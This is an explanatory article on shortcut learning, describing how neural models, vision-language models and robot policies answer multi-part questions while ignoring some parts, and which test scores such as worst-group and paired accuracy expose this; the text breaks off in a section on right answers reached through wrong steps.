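# Shortcut learning in neural models: how a system can answer multi-part questions while ignoring some of the parts

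## What it means to ignore part of a question

A neural network can often fit its training examples with a much simpler rule than the one its designers wanted. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, and the process shortcut learning. One form occurs when a question has several parts, such as two facts to connect or a picture and a question about it. The network works out its answer from some of the parts and ignores the others. Its answers are still usually right on ordinary test data.

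Ignoring part of a question matters when someone is relying on that part, as a doctor does when asking a vision-language model about a scan. These models take in images and text and produce text. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes how often they give a plausible answer when the image is blank or shows an unrelated scan.

### Compound questions and their parts

A compound question is one whose correct answer depends on two or more parts together. A part can be a fact, a condition, a clue, an image, an instruction, or the stem of a multiple-choice item (the text before the options). Something counts as a part only if changing it alone would change the correct answer in at least one case, so background detail that never affects the answer is not a part. A shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer to a compound question on the usual data without using every part.

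Some compound questions require chaining facts together. Answering "Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?" takes two steps, or hops. The first identifies Mary Shelley as the author, and the second identifies her mother as Mary Wollstonecraft. The second hop depends on the first, and Mary Shelley, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity that connects them. If a model has to answer from a handful of documents and only one of them names anyone's mother, it can return that name without identifying who wrote *Frankenstein*. This is called disconnected reasoning, because the model never uses one fact to find or interpret the other.

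Other multi-part questions combine conditions, such as "Is the object red and round?", where the answer is yes only if both conditions hold. Search questions often have the same form with more conditions, and the answer is the one person or place that meets them all.

A third kind of multi-part question pairs an image with text, such as a photograph of a kitchen with the question "What colour is the banana?" The answer depends on the photograph, since the banana may well be green, but a model that is not given the photograph can say "yellow" and will usually be right.

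The last kind pairs a scene with an instruction. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements; roboticists call the trained model a policy. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) tested three policies trained on the OXE dataset, a large pool of robot recordings. When instructed in a simulator to put the spoon on the towel, all three consistently made the movements for picking up a coke, a task from a different portion of the training data.

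### A thousand objects

The red-and-round question is simple enough to count by hand. Take a training set of 1,000 items with the following make-up.

| Object | Items | Correct answer | Answer from colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and round | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| Not red | 475 | No | No |
| Red but not round | 25 | No | Yes |

A rule that uses only colour, answering yes to anything red, gets 975 of the 1,000 items right, or 97.5%. Always answering yes would get 50%. The colour rule therefore captures a great deal about these data without any information about shape.

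For the 475 objects that are not red, a solver that knows the colour can correctly skip the shape, because shape cannot affect the answer. Skipping shape is a shortcut only for the 525 red objects, where shape does decide the answer and about 95% of the objects happen to be round. A solver that never checks shape gets only the 25 red objects of other shapes wrong. These 25 are the separating items for shape, meaning the items that a solver gets wrong if it ignores that part of the question. The separating items for colour would be any round objects among the 475, since a solver that looked only at shape would say yes to those.

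### How a part becomes unnecessary

Shape is nearly unnecessary in these data because colour predicts the answer statistically. The standard measure of shape's remaining contribution is conditional mutual information, which is how much information, in bits, one part adds about the answer once the other parts are known. Here it is small but above zero, so a model that also learned shape would lower its training loss (the error that training reduces) only slightly. *APT* (2026) proves a bound of this sort for robot policies that see the scene and ignore the instruction.

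Robot data are full of such correlations, because the task in a recording is often obvious from the picture. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) uses the term "vision shortcut" for a policy that uses the camera image as a substitute for the instruction. The correlation can be unrelated to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* describes an experiment in which a policy was fine-tuned on two sets of real recordings, one pairing camera viewpoint A with instruction C and the other pairing viewpoint B with instruction D. When given instruction D from viewpoint A, the policy carried out C. A rule based on the viewpoint and a rule based on the instruction fit the recordings equally well, so the data alone could not determine which one the policy would learn. A policy can also rely on the instruction instead of the scene. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes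 training data in which the instruction is enough to select a familiar movement, even though the policy also sees the scene.

A part can also be redundant because some of the other parts already identify the answer. Consider "Which scientist was born in Warsaw, won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences and died in 1934?" Only Marie Curie has won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences, so that clue identifies her on its own. A solver can stop there without making a mistake or relying on a correlation, but its correct answer is no evidence that it checked the birthplace or the year of death. Collecting more questions of the same kind would not help. Someone has to rewrite the question so that no smaller set of clues is enough to identify the answer.

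A model can also answer from memory. A language model trained on a large amount of text may have seen a sentence naming Mary Wollstonecraft as the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*. It can then repeat the name without taking either hop or using any document that comes with the question. This depends as much on the model as on the question, because models trained on different text can recall different things. It can also change over time. A year after someone writes a two-hop question, the question and its answer may be on the web, and a model trained on that page may no longer need either hop.

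*MIRAGE* (Asadi et al., 2026) found that on three benchmarks of image questions, at least one leading model answered three quarters of the questions correctly without the image. The wording of the questions may have made the likely answer easy to guess or given it away outright, or the model may have seen the test before. The score alone does not show which of these happened. Repairing the benchmark depends on knowing the cause, because balancing the answers does not help if the model has memorised the test.

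### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists encountered this problem long before neural networks existed. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse named Hans that seemed to read, do arithmetic and recognise musical notes, tapping out its answers with a hoof. Pfungst's *Clever Hans*, first published in German in 1907, describes the experiments that explained the performance. When the questioner knew which number was on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present knew, he was correct in 8% of 49. In tests with large blinders, Hans was correct 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He was ignoring the question and watching for a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. When Pfungst asked for the sum of three and four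 but deliberately stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times. Hans would also start tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note.

Machine learning researchers found a similar problem in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, argued that the answer should depend on both sentences, but showed that on six of ten datasets a model that saw only the hypothesis did better than always giving the most common answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced the problem to how the hypotheses were written. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to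 invent a hypothesis for each label. A quick way to contradict a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks is to write that she is not taking money for them, so words like "not" and "nobody" were evidence of contradiction whatever the premise was. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, combined these results with similar ones from computer vision, robotics and hiring software. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. As a demonstration, they trained a network to tell stars from moons using images in which the stars always sat in two corners and the moons in the other two, and the network learned to tell them apart by position. Their definition is wider than the one for compound questions because it also covers a network that uses the image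 but relies on the wrong feature of it.

### Claims about data and claims about models

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the shortcut opportunities in a dataset from the rule that a network learns. Much of the confusion in later work comes from conflating the two. The claim that a solver can answer these questions without the part is about the data, and any solver that does so proves it. A partial-input test, which removes the part and measures accuracy on what remains, provides this kind of evidence. Whether a particular trained model responds to the part is a separate question. Answering it requires a swap test, which involves changing the part, holding the rest fixed and checking whether that model's answer changes when it should.

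The 97.5% in the red-and-round example is a property of the data and doesn't show what any particular network learned from them. One network may have learned to use colour alone and another both properties. Testing each network on a red cube would show which it had learned.

Gururangan and colleagues moved rather quickly from a finding about data to a claim about models. They split the test items by whether the label could be predicted from the hypothesis alone. Three strong models did much worse on the items where it could not, and they concluded that the models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. Yet on one dataset the best of the three still got 72.7% of these harder items right, with three labels to choose from, which would be hard to do without using the premise.

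Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly. They chose 600 items from two inference datasets that cruder models had already answered correctly, which suggested that the wording gave away the answer. They then rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed, but left the sentence with the giveaway as it was. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she walks the ox through a green field, and in the new one she rides it in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would still have answered "contradiction". RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, gave the new correct answer 75% to 90% of the time in seven of the eight kinds of edit. In the eighth, from "neutral" to "entailment", it was correct only 42% of the time, a result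 that deserves more attention than the paper's summary gives it. Still, the title is mostly right, because the model usually used the context even though the data allowed it to skip it.

Similarly, a vision-language model that answers an image question without the image may still use the image when it has one. Its answer shows only that it doesn't react when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that this is hard to correct with instructions. When they gave models no image but told them to base every statement on the visual evidence, almost all the models became more likely to answer as if they had seen one.

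A model's failure without part of the question also doesn't prove that it understands that part. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber gave a hypothesis-only model a single word of the premise, and it solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. This kind of shortcut needs a little of both sentences, so a test that removes the whole premise can't detect it. A model using the shortcut does respond to the premise, but in a way that has little to do with understanding it.

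Even when a task can be done without using the instruction, some models still depend on it, and some of the clearest evidence for this is recent and comes from robots. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with tasks grouped in suites of ten. They gave each policy the instruction for a different task in the same suite but kept the original scene and success criterion. In one suite, where the robot must pick up the correct one of two black bowls, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 74% of the time, while its simpler relative, OpenVLA, succeeded 2.4% of the time. In another suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the goal, and every policy scored zero.

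On the bowl tasks, then, OpenVLA-OFT very often succeeds using the scene alone, while OpenVLA does not. Both policies have the same underlying language model and learned from the same demonstrations, but the comparison is imperfect because OpenVLA-OFT also receives images from a wrist camera and readings of the arm's position. Either of these might make the instruction easier to do without. A wrong instruction can also send a robot to the wrong bowl, so OpenVLA's 2.4% probably overstates how much it needs the right one.

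## Why training can leave a part unused

Training changes a network to lower its loss, so whether the network learns to use a part of a question depends first on how much that part can lower the loss. For the most common loss function, two ideas from information theory give this amount exactly.

### Entropy and cross-entropy

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an answer is. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible answers, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is certain has an entropy of 0. In the red-and-round data half the answers are yes, so the entropy is 1 bit when nothing is known about the object. If the object is not red, the answer must be no, and the entropy falls to 0. If it is red, the odds are 500 to 25 in favour of yes, and the entropy is 0.276 bits.

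Most classifiers and language models minimise cross-entropy loss in training. The model gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss on an item is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, 1 bit if it was 50%, and about 10 bits if it was 0.1%. Software usually uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

For any input, the average cross-entropy equals the entropy of the answer plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. A model therefore minimizes its average loss by outputting the true probabilities. If the only information it uses is that an object is red, its loss is lowest when it assigns "yes" a probability of 95.2%. If it assigned 100%, the loss on each of the 25 red objects of other shapes would be infinite.

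### The cost of ignoring a part

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* uses these facts to work out what a model loses by ignoring an image. The same argument applies to any part of a multi-part question. Here, A is the answer, V is the ignored part and Q is the rest of the question.

1. A model that can use everything does best by reporting the true probability of each answer given both Q and V. Its loss is then H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows both.
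2. A model that ignores V has to report the same probabilities whatever V contains. It does best by reporting the odds given Q alone, which average over every V that occurs with that Q. Its loss is H(A | Q).
3. The difference between the two losses is H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V). This is the definition of I(A; V | Q), the conditional mutual information between the answer and the ignored part, given the rest.

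Ignoring a part therefore raises the lowest achievable loss by exactly the number of bits of information that part adds about the answer. In the red-and-round data, the best model that ignores shape has these losses.

| Object | Items | Loss on each item (bits) | Total loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and round | 500 | 0.070 | 35.2 |
| Red but not round | 25 | 4.392 | 109.8 |
| Not red | 475 | 0 | 0 |
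| All | 1,000 | 0.145 on average | 145.0 |

A model that uses both colour and shape can reach a loss of zero, so ignoring shape adds 0.145 bits of loss per item. This is the share of red objects, 0.525, multiplied by the 0.276 bits of uncertainty about each. A model with no information would lose 1 bit per item, so using colour alone achieves about 85% of the possible improvement. Three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 25 separating items. If there were only five of them, and 495 objects that are not red to keep the total at 1,000, ignoring shape would add only 0.040 bits per item.

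The proof assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities, and it uses the average loss over the whole population of questions, not a finite training set. The paper concludes that the training loss "cannot identify grounding", meaning that one can't tell from a low loss whether the model uses the image. This is true of a model whose loss is close to the minimum. But unless the image adds no information about the answer, using the image lowers the achievable loss, so a model that reached the minimum would have to use it.

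Robot policies often train on other loss functions, so the figure in bits doesn't apply to them directly. But a part that adds no information cannot lower any loss, and *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) shows how easily robot data can produce this extreme case. Given the scene, the information an instruction adds about the right movement cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction itself. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction to open the cabinet, the scene already determines the instruction, so the instruction adds nothing.

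Lian and colleagues then trained a policy on four suites of LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark, without showing it any instructions. In the three suites where each scene has one task, it succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time, compared with 92.0% to 98.8% for a policy that had the instructions. In the fourth suite, Goal, ten tasks share one scene, and the policy without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the policy that had them.

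This is good evidence about the data, but it doesn't support Lian and colleagues' further conclusion that standard policies often ignore language. How a policy behaves without ever receiving instructions isn't evidence of how another policy uses them. Their own results include a counterexample. They trained both kinds of policy on two large collections of real robot recordings and tested them in a simulator. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the standard policy succeeded 55.2% of the time, so the standard policy can hardly have been ignoring its instructions. Lian and colleagues call the two policies' training losses of 0.13 and 0.08 comparable, although the first is more than 60% higher.

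### When a part is worth learning

The theorem compares the best model that ignores a part with the best model overall. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* acknowledges that this comparison doesn't establish which of them training will find. If the two perform almost equally well, other factors can determine the outcome.

One factor is how complicated the better rule is. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a learner as compressing the training answers into as few bits as possible. The compressed file has to contain both the rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. A more complex rule is worth adopting when the bits it saves on each item, multiplied by the number of items, exceed the extra bits needed to describe it.

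For the 1,000 objects, using shape saves 145 bits. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that the rule takes 500 more bits to describe with shape than without it. An ideal compressor would then ignore shape until it had about 3,450 items. So on the compression account, more data of the same kind can separate a model that uses a part from one that ignores it, provided the part adds some information. If it adds none, the saving stays at zero however many items there are. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* holds instead that adding such data cannot reveal whether a model uses the image.

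Marty and colleagues tested their account on images of handwritten digits. The networks had to classify each digit as smaller or greater than 5, and the digit's colour was a simpler but less reliable clue than its shape. As the training set grew, the networks switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor. Every image also carried a watermark. The watermarks predicted the answer very well in training, but using them meant memorising many arbitrary patterns. With enough data, memorising them also becomes worthwhile, and the network acquires a new shortcut that fails when the watermarks change, so more data does not always help.

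### How learning one part slows the learning of another

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments, and what they learn early affects what they learn later. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for one such effect, in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones that are just as informative.

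Suppose a network trained on the red-and-round data scores each object by adding a contribution from its colour to one from its shape. With cross-entropy, each item pulls on that score with a strength equal to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. At the start this is 0.5 for every item, so the 525 red objects pull towards using shape with a total strength of 262.5. Once the network has learned the odds for red objects, each of the 500 round ones pulls with a strength of only 0.048, while each of the 25 that are not round pulls with 0.952. The total is now 47.6, less than a fifth of what it was, although shape is as informative as before. Half of that comes from the 25 separating items. Without them, the network could become ever more confident from colour alone, and the pull would shrink towards zero.

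*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with points in a plane forming two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a small shift opened a narrow gap between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for reducing overfitting did not change this. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, strengthening one feature weakens the trained network's response to another. The proof covers two interacting features, two classes and extremely wide networks that behave almost like linear functions of their weights. Real networks fit that description only roughly, so the theorem is more useful for showing that starvation can happen than for predicting its extent.

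### Which part the network learns first

A feature can get a head start in training if the network can easily extract it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease of extraction availability and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the answer. In one of their artificial datasets, one feature indicated the right class 90% of the time and another 85%, but the less reliable feature had a signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the less reliable feature more than the best possible classifier would. Deeper networks were more biased towards it, while linear ones were relatively unbiased. Networks showed the same bias with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, when the circle was larger but less reliable. Training can therefore produce a rule that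 is clearly worse, even on the training data, because the better clue is harder to extract.

In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, each image placed a handwritten 0 or 1 beside a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was always enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change their answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts this experiment and reports that the highest-ranked components of networks trained on the task generally do respond to the photographs. A network can evidently learn something about a part of its input even when that part has no visible effect on its answers.

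Researchers usually describe shortcut learning as a preference for simple features. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training, raises another possibility: networks may favour common patterns, which may tend to be simple. The optimiser may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves that features explaining more of the variation in the data have an early advantage. It also proves that computing each adjustment from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, whereas the randomness of small batches favours features that are always correct. This second result assumes that networks contain specialised subnetworks for different features. Most large models train on small batches and still learn shortcuts, so the randomness alone can't prevent them.

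When the parts are different types of input, such as images and text, they can also compete. *Modality Competition* (2022) analyses networks that learn from two types of input together. It proves that for each class the network quickly learns the features of one type and barely learns those of the other. The random starting weights determine which type it learns.

Developers build most current vision-language models by adding vision to a language model already trained on a large amount of text. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that the text pathway therefore begins near its optimum and starves the vision pathway of training signal. This is plausible, but the paper's most striking training result doesn't establish it. After fine-tuning on questions with their correct images, a model answered as if a blank or wrong image were valid 96.4% of the time, up from 44.7%. Yet its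 accuracy with the correct images also rose, from 49.0% to 56.2%. The training data contained no blank or wrong images, so nothing discouraged the model from answering when given one, which could explain the first increase without any starvation.

### Swapped instructions in three suites

Robots allow a sharper test of the account, because the same policy can learn some tasks that require the instruction and others where it adds nothing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares three of the LIBERO suites. In Goal, only the instruction identifies the task. In Object, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the layout identifies it too. In Spatial, the suite with the two black bowls, all ten tasks share one goal and differ only in where the objects start.

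Xie and Alanwar set up the scene for one task, gave the policy the instruction for another task that was possible in that scene, and recorded which task it completed. This swap wasn't possible in Spatial, where the tasks share a goal, so there they relied on trials in which the instruction was gibberish or an empty string. They ran 21,350 trials on OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 on π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence.

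| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT obeys a swapped instruction | π0.5 obeys a swapped instruction | OpenVLA-OFT completes the intended task, instruction unreadable | π0.5 completes the intended task, instruction unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 97% | 97% | 10–13% | 7–12% |
| Object | 0–1% | 28% | 97–100% | 62–72% |
| Spatial | No swap possible | No swap possible | 61–64% | 76–79% |

OpenVLA-OFT fits the account closely in Goal and Object. The policy followed the instruction in Goal, where nothing else indicated the task, but in Object, where the layout was enough, it carried out the scene's usual task even when the instruction named another visible object. These results came from separately trained versions of the policy, but a single version trained on all four LIBERO suites behaved almost the same way, following 98% of swapped instructions in Goal and none in Object. When the instruction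 in Goal was unreadable, the policy usually fell back on one default task, such as turning on the stove.

π0.5 is harder to explain. In Object it obeyed the swapped instruction in 28% of trials, did the scene's usual task in 30% and completed neither in 42%. The instruction added no information in this suite, yet it still had a strong effect on what the robot did. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference between the policies to their training recipes. But the two also differ in design and in their earlier training, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Even OpenVLA-OFT didn't treat all redundant instructions alike, since it managed without a readable instruction far better in Object than in Spatial.

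### The coloured square

Xie and Alanwar tested whether redundancy causes a policy to ignore its instructions by trying to create the effect within one suite. Comparing suites couldn't establish this, because they also differ in their objects, layouts and movements. They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on the Goal demonstrations twice, once without squares and once with a small square painted in the corner of every image from the main camera. The square was a different colour for each of the ten tasks, so the image identified the task and the instruction added no information. If redundancy alone makes a policy ignore its instructions, the policy trained with squares should have behaved as OpenVLA-OFT did in Object.

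After 15,005 training steps on images in which a square always identified the task, the policy had apparently not learned to use the square. When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for the policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task that the square indicated in only 7% to 8% of trials, compared with 3% to 6% for the policy trained without squares. Removing the square or changing its colour changed no result by more than 5 points, about the margin of error.

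This result is consistent with the theorem. When the square is present, neither it nor the instruction adds anything to the other, so a policy can reach the same minimum loss by using either one or both. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which it will use. The result does contradict the stronger claim that redundancy in the data is enough to make a model ignore a part.

Xie and Alanwar attribute the result to the base model's working instruction pathway, which fitted the demonstrations before the policy could learn what the colours meant. That may be true, but OpenVLA-OFT also had a pretrained instruction pathway in the Object suite, and there the policy relied on the layout instead. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the vision encoder already represented the layout. Unless researchers separately measure which pathway has a head start, this kind of explanation can fit either outcome.

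Availability could also explain both results. The layout fills much of the picture, while the square covered less than 2% of one camera's image, and random cropping cut off part of it in some training images. Repeating the experiment with a much larger square would test that explanation. To test the head start, one could first train a policy with the squares present and the instructions unreadable, then restore the instructions and see which clue it follows when the two conflict.

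## Why accuracy does not show it, and which scores do

Developers usually test a model on data from the same source as its training data, where ignoring a part rarely lowers the score by much. Suppose a test set has the same mix as the 1,000 red-and-round objects. One model uses colour alone. A second uses both colour and shape but gets a random 3% of the items wrong. The colour-only model scores 97.5% and the second 97.0%, so a ranking by accuracy puts the worse model first.

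A larger test set would only make the wrong ranking more certain. With 1,000 items, a gap of half a point could easily be due to chance, but with a million the colour-only model would almost certainly score higher. Its only mistakes are on the separating items for shape, which make up 2.5% of the data, so it outscores any model that uses both parts but gets more than 2.5% of items wrong. If those items made up 0.5% of the data, a model that used both parts would need 99.5% accuracy to match the colour-only model.

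Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal differences between two runs of the same training recipe. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. They did equally well on ordinary test data, but their results diverged on stress tests of particular abilities.

### Scores that reverse the ranking

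Other test sets and scoring rules rank the two models correctly. The table below adds a third model that always answers "no", because this model can easily do well on some of the scores that expose the colour-only model.

| Score | Colour only | Both parts, 3% random errors | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the usual data | 97.5% | 97.0% | 50% |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of all four colour-shape combinations | 75% | 97% | 75% |
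| Accuracy on separating items for shape | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Paired accuracy, shape changed | 0% | 94% | 0% |

Balancing the four combinations lowers the colour-only model's accuracy to 75%. Always answering "no" scores the same, since only one combination in four is both red and round. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) uses a stricter balanced test, in which the suspected shortcut has no correlation with the correct answer. This works for a feature that is irrelevant to the question, such as the background of a bird photograph, but it can't work for colour here, because colour is part of the question and should predict the answer.

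Accuracy on separating items is the most direct score for testing whether a model ignores a particular part. Researchers often call it bias-conflicting accuracy, as the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) does. Each part needs its own set of these items. The score should also be reported alongside another one, because the correct answer for every red object that isn't round is "no", and a model that always answers "no" gets them all right.

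### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy avoids that problem by including every kind of item. The tester divides the items into groups, usually by the correct answer and any possible shortcut feature, and reports the model's accuracy on its worst group. The colour-only model fails on red objects that aren't round, and the model that always answers "no" fails on red, round ones. This score suits a test with several possible shortcuts because the tester doesn't have to predict which group the model will do worst on. However, the items need labels for every feature that defines the groups.

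Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed how large the gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network averaged 97.3% on test data but scored 60.0% on its worst group. The background isn't part of the question here, but the scoring works the same way for a compound question.

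The same network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted those images without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. Separating items can therefore reveal a shortcut only if the model hasn't trained on them.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, measured worst-group accuracy for 194 vision-language models. In one test, models had to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, could both suggest the wrong answer. Two models with 83.1% and 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst groups, where guessing would be expected to score 50%. Because ImageNet is a different task, this comparison doesn't show what an average hides within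 a single test, but it does show the risk of choosing a model by its general accuracy. Choosing a bigger model wouldn't have helped either, because size had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy on the car test.

The worst group can differ between models, as *Out of Spuriousity* points out, so two models' scores may describe different items. Small groups also bias the score downward, because a group can come out lowest by chance. If a model is truly 97% accurate on each of eight groups and the test has 25 items per group, there is a 78% chance that its worst group will score 92% or less.

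### Paired accuracy

In a paired test, two items differ in one part, and the difference changes the correct answer. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both items right. For example, a red ball and a red cube make a pair that tests shape. The colour-only model answers "yes" to both, so it gets half the items right and none of the pairs. The model with 3% random errors gets 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%, of the pairs right. Coin-flip guessing gets about 25%.

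Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work out what paired accuracy is possible for a given accuracy on single items, a. Paired accuracy can be as high as a, if the errors fall two to a pair. The minimum is 2a − 1, if every error falls in a different pair, or zero if 2a − 1 is negative. A model with 75% accuracy on single items can therefore have a paired accuracy anywhere from 50% to 75%. Errors unrelated to the pairing would give about a², or 56%.

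A model that ignores the changed part tends towards the lower limit, because it gives both items the same answer and gets exactly one of them right. Johnson and Marasović reanalysed earlier results in which a grammatical parser and a reading-comprehension model had nearly the same paired accuracy, 17.3% and 17.6%. Their accuracies on single items were 55.3% and 40.1%, so if their errors had been unrelated, their paired scores would have been about 31% and 16%. The parser therefore got one item right and the other wrong far more often than it would have with unrelated errors. This comparison requires a paper to report both scores, and it assumes that all items are equally hard, which real items are not.

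*PhysMind* (2026) describes a system that turns videos into runnable computer simulations. Its test uses pairs of scenes that have objects in the same positions but differ in a hidden physical property, so the objects touch in only one scene. The system got 59.64% of the scenes right, but it got both scenes right in only 27.09% of pairs, so it must have given the same answer to both scenes in about 65% of pairs. GPT-5.5 got both scenes right in 22.4% of pairs, slightly less than the 22.9% for random guessing.

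Models that generate video do no better on a similar test. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of them pairs of nearly identical starting images, such as a box at the edge of a table, just short of the point where it would tip, and the same box just past that point. The best model generated the correct outcome for both images in 18.3% of pairs. Luo and colleagues counted unclear videos as wrong, which somewhat lowers the scores relative to the 25% expected from guessing. But the main cause of the low scores was that the models usually generated the same outcome for both images. They did so in 72% of the clearly judged pairs of real scenes and 89% of the simulated ones.

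A model that changes its answer at any visible difference could also get some pairs right. To detect this, Luo and colleagues added control pairs, in which an object moved by the same distance without changing the outcome. The video models changed their predictions about as often on these as on the pairs where the outcome did change. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in text, changed its answer for 61% of the moves that changed the outcome and 15% of the control moves.

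Of the three scores, paired accuracy gives the clearest evidence that a model uses a particular part, but someone has to write the pairs. It is the best choice when a part is easy to edit without disturbing the rest. When editing is impractical, as with many medical scans, it is easier to score the model on separating items or labelled groups from existing data.

### How many items to test

The 1,000 objects contain only 25 separating items for shape, and a score on 25 items is imprecise. If a model gets 20 of them right (80%), the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 61% to 91%. With 320 right out of 400, also 80%, the interval narrows to about 76% to 84%. Since only 2.5% of the objects are separating items, getting 400 would take about 16,000 objects, so it is usually better to write separating items or search for them deliberately.

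These figures come from the Wilson interval. If p is the share of items a model got right, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails on small tests. If a model gets all 25 items right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the familiar intervals were usually too narrow. Even with 100 items, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

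Twenty-five items are still enough to detect a model that completely ignores a part. The colour-only model would get none right, with an interval from 0% to 13%. The model with 3% random errors would typically get 24 right, with an interval from 80% to 99%. Larger samples matter when a model uses the part only some of the time, or when two models have similar scores.

The calculation assumes that the items are independent. Ten questions about each of 40 photographs are not 400 independent items, because a photograph that confuses the model can make it answer all ten questions wrong. For paired accuracy, n is the number of pairs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

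### Right answers from wrong steps

Every score described so far uses only the final answer, so none of them can detect a missing step, even when the model writes out its steps and a reader could notice that one is missing. A study from November 2026 shows that the steps can be wrong when the answer is right.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or returning the most frequent letter. Each function is a part of the question, and their order matters. The researchers tested the models on sequences they had kept out of the training data. "Direct" models learned from the final output alone, while "step-by-step" models also learned to write the output of each function along the way.

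Different sequences of functions can give the same result, which Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence. For the word "banana", keeping the vowels and then finding the most frequent letter gives "a", and so does the opposite order. A model that has learned one order can therefore get the other right while ignoring the order it was given. With "pepper", the first order gives "e", but the second gives nothing because the most frequent letter is "p", which isn't a vowel. This makes "pepper", unlike "banana", a separating item for the order of the functions.

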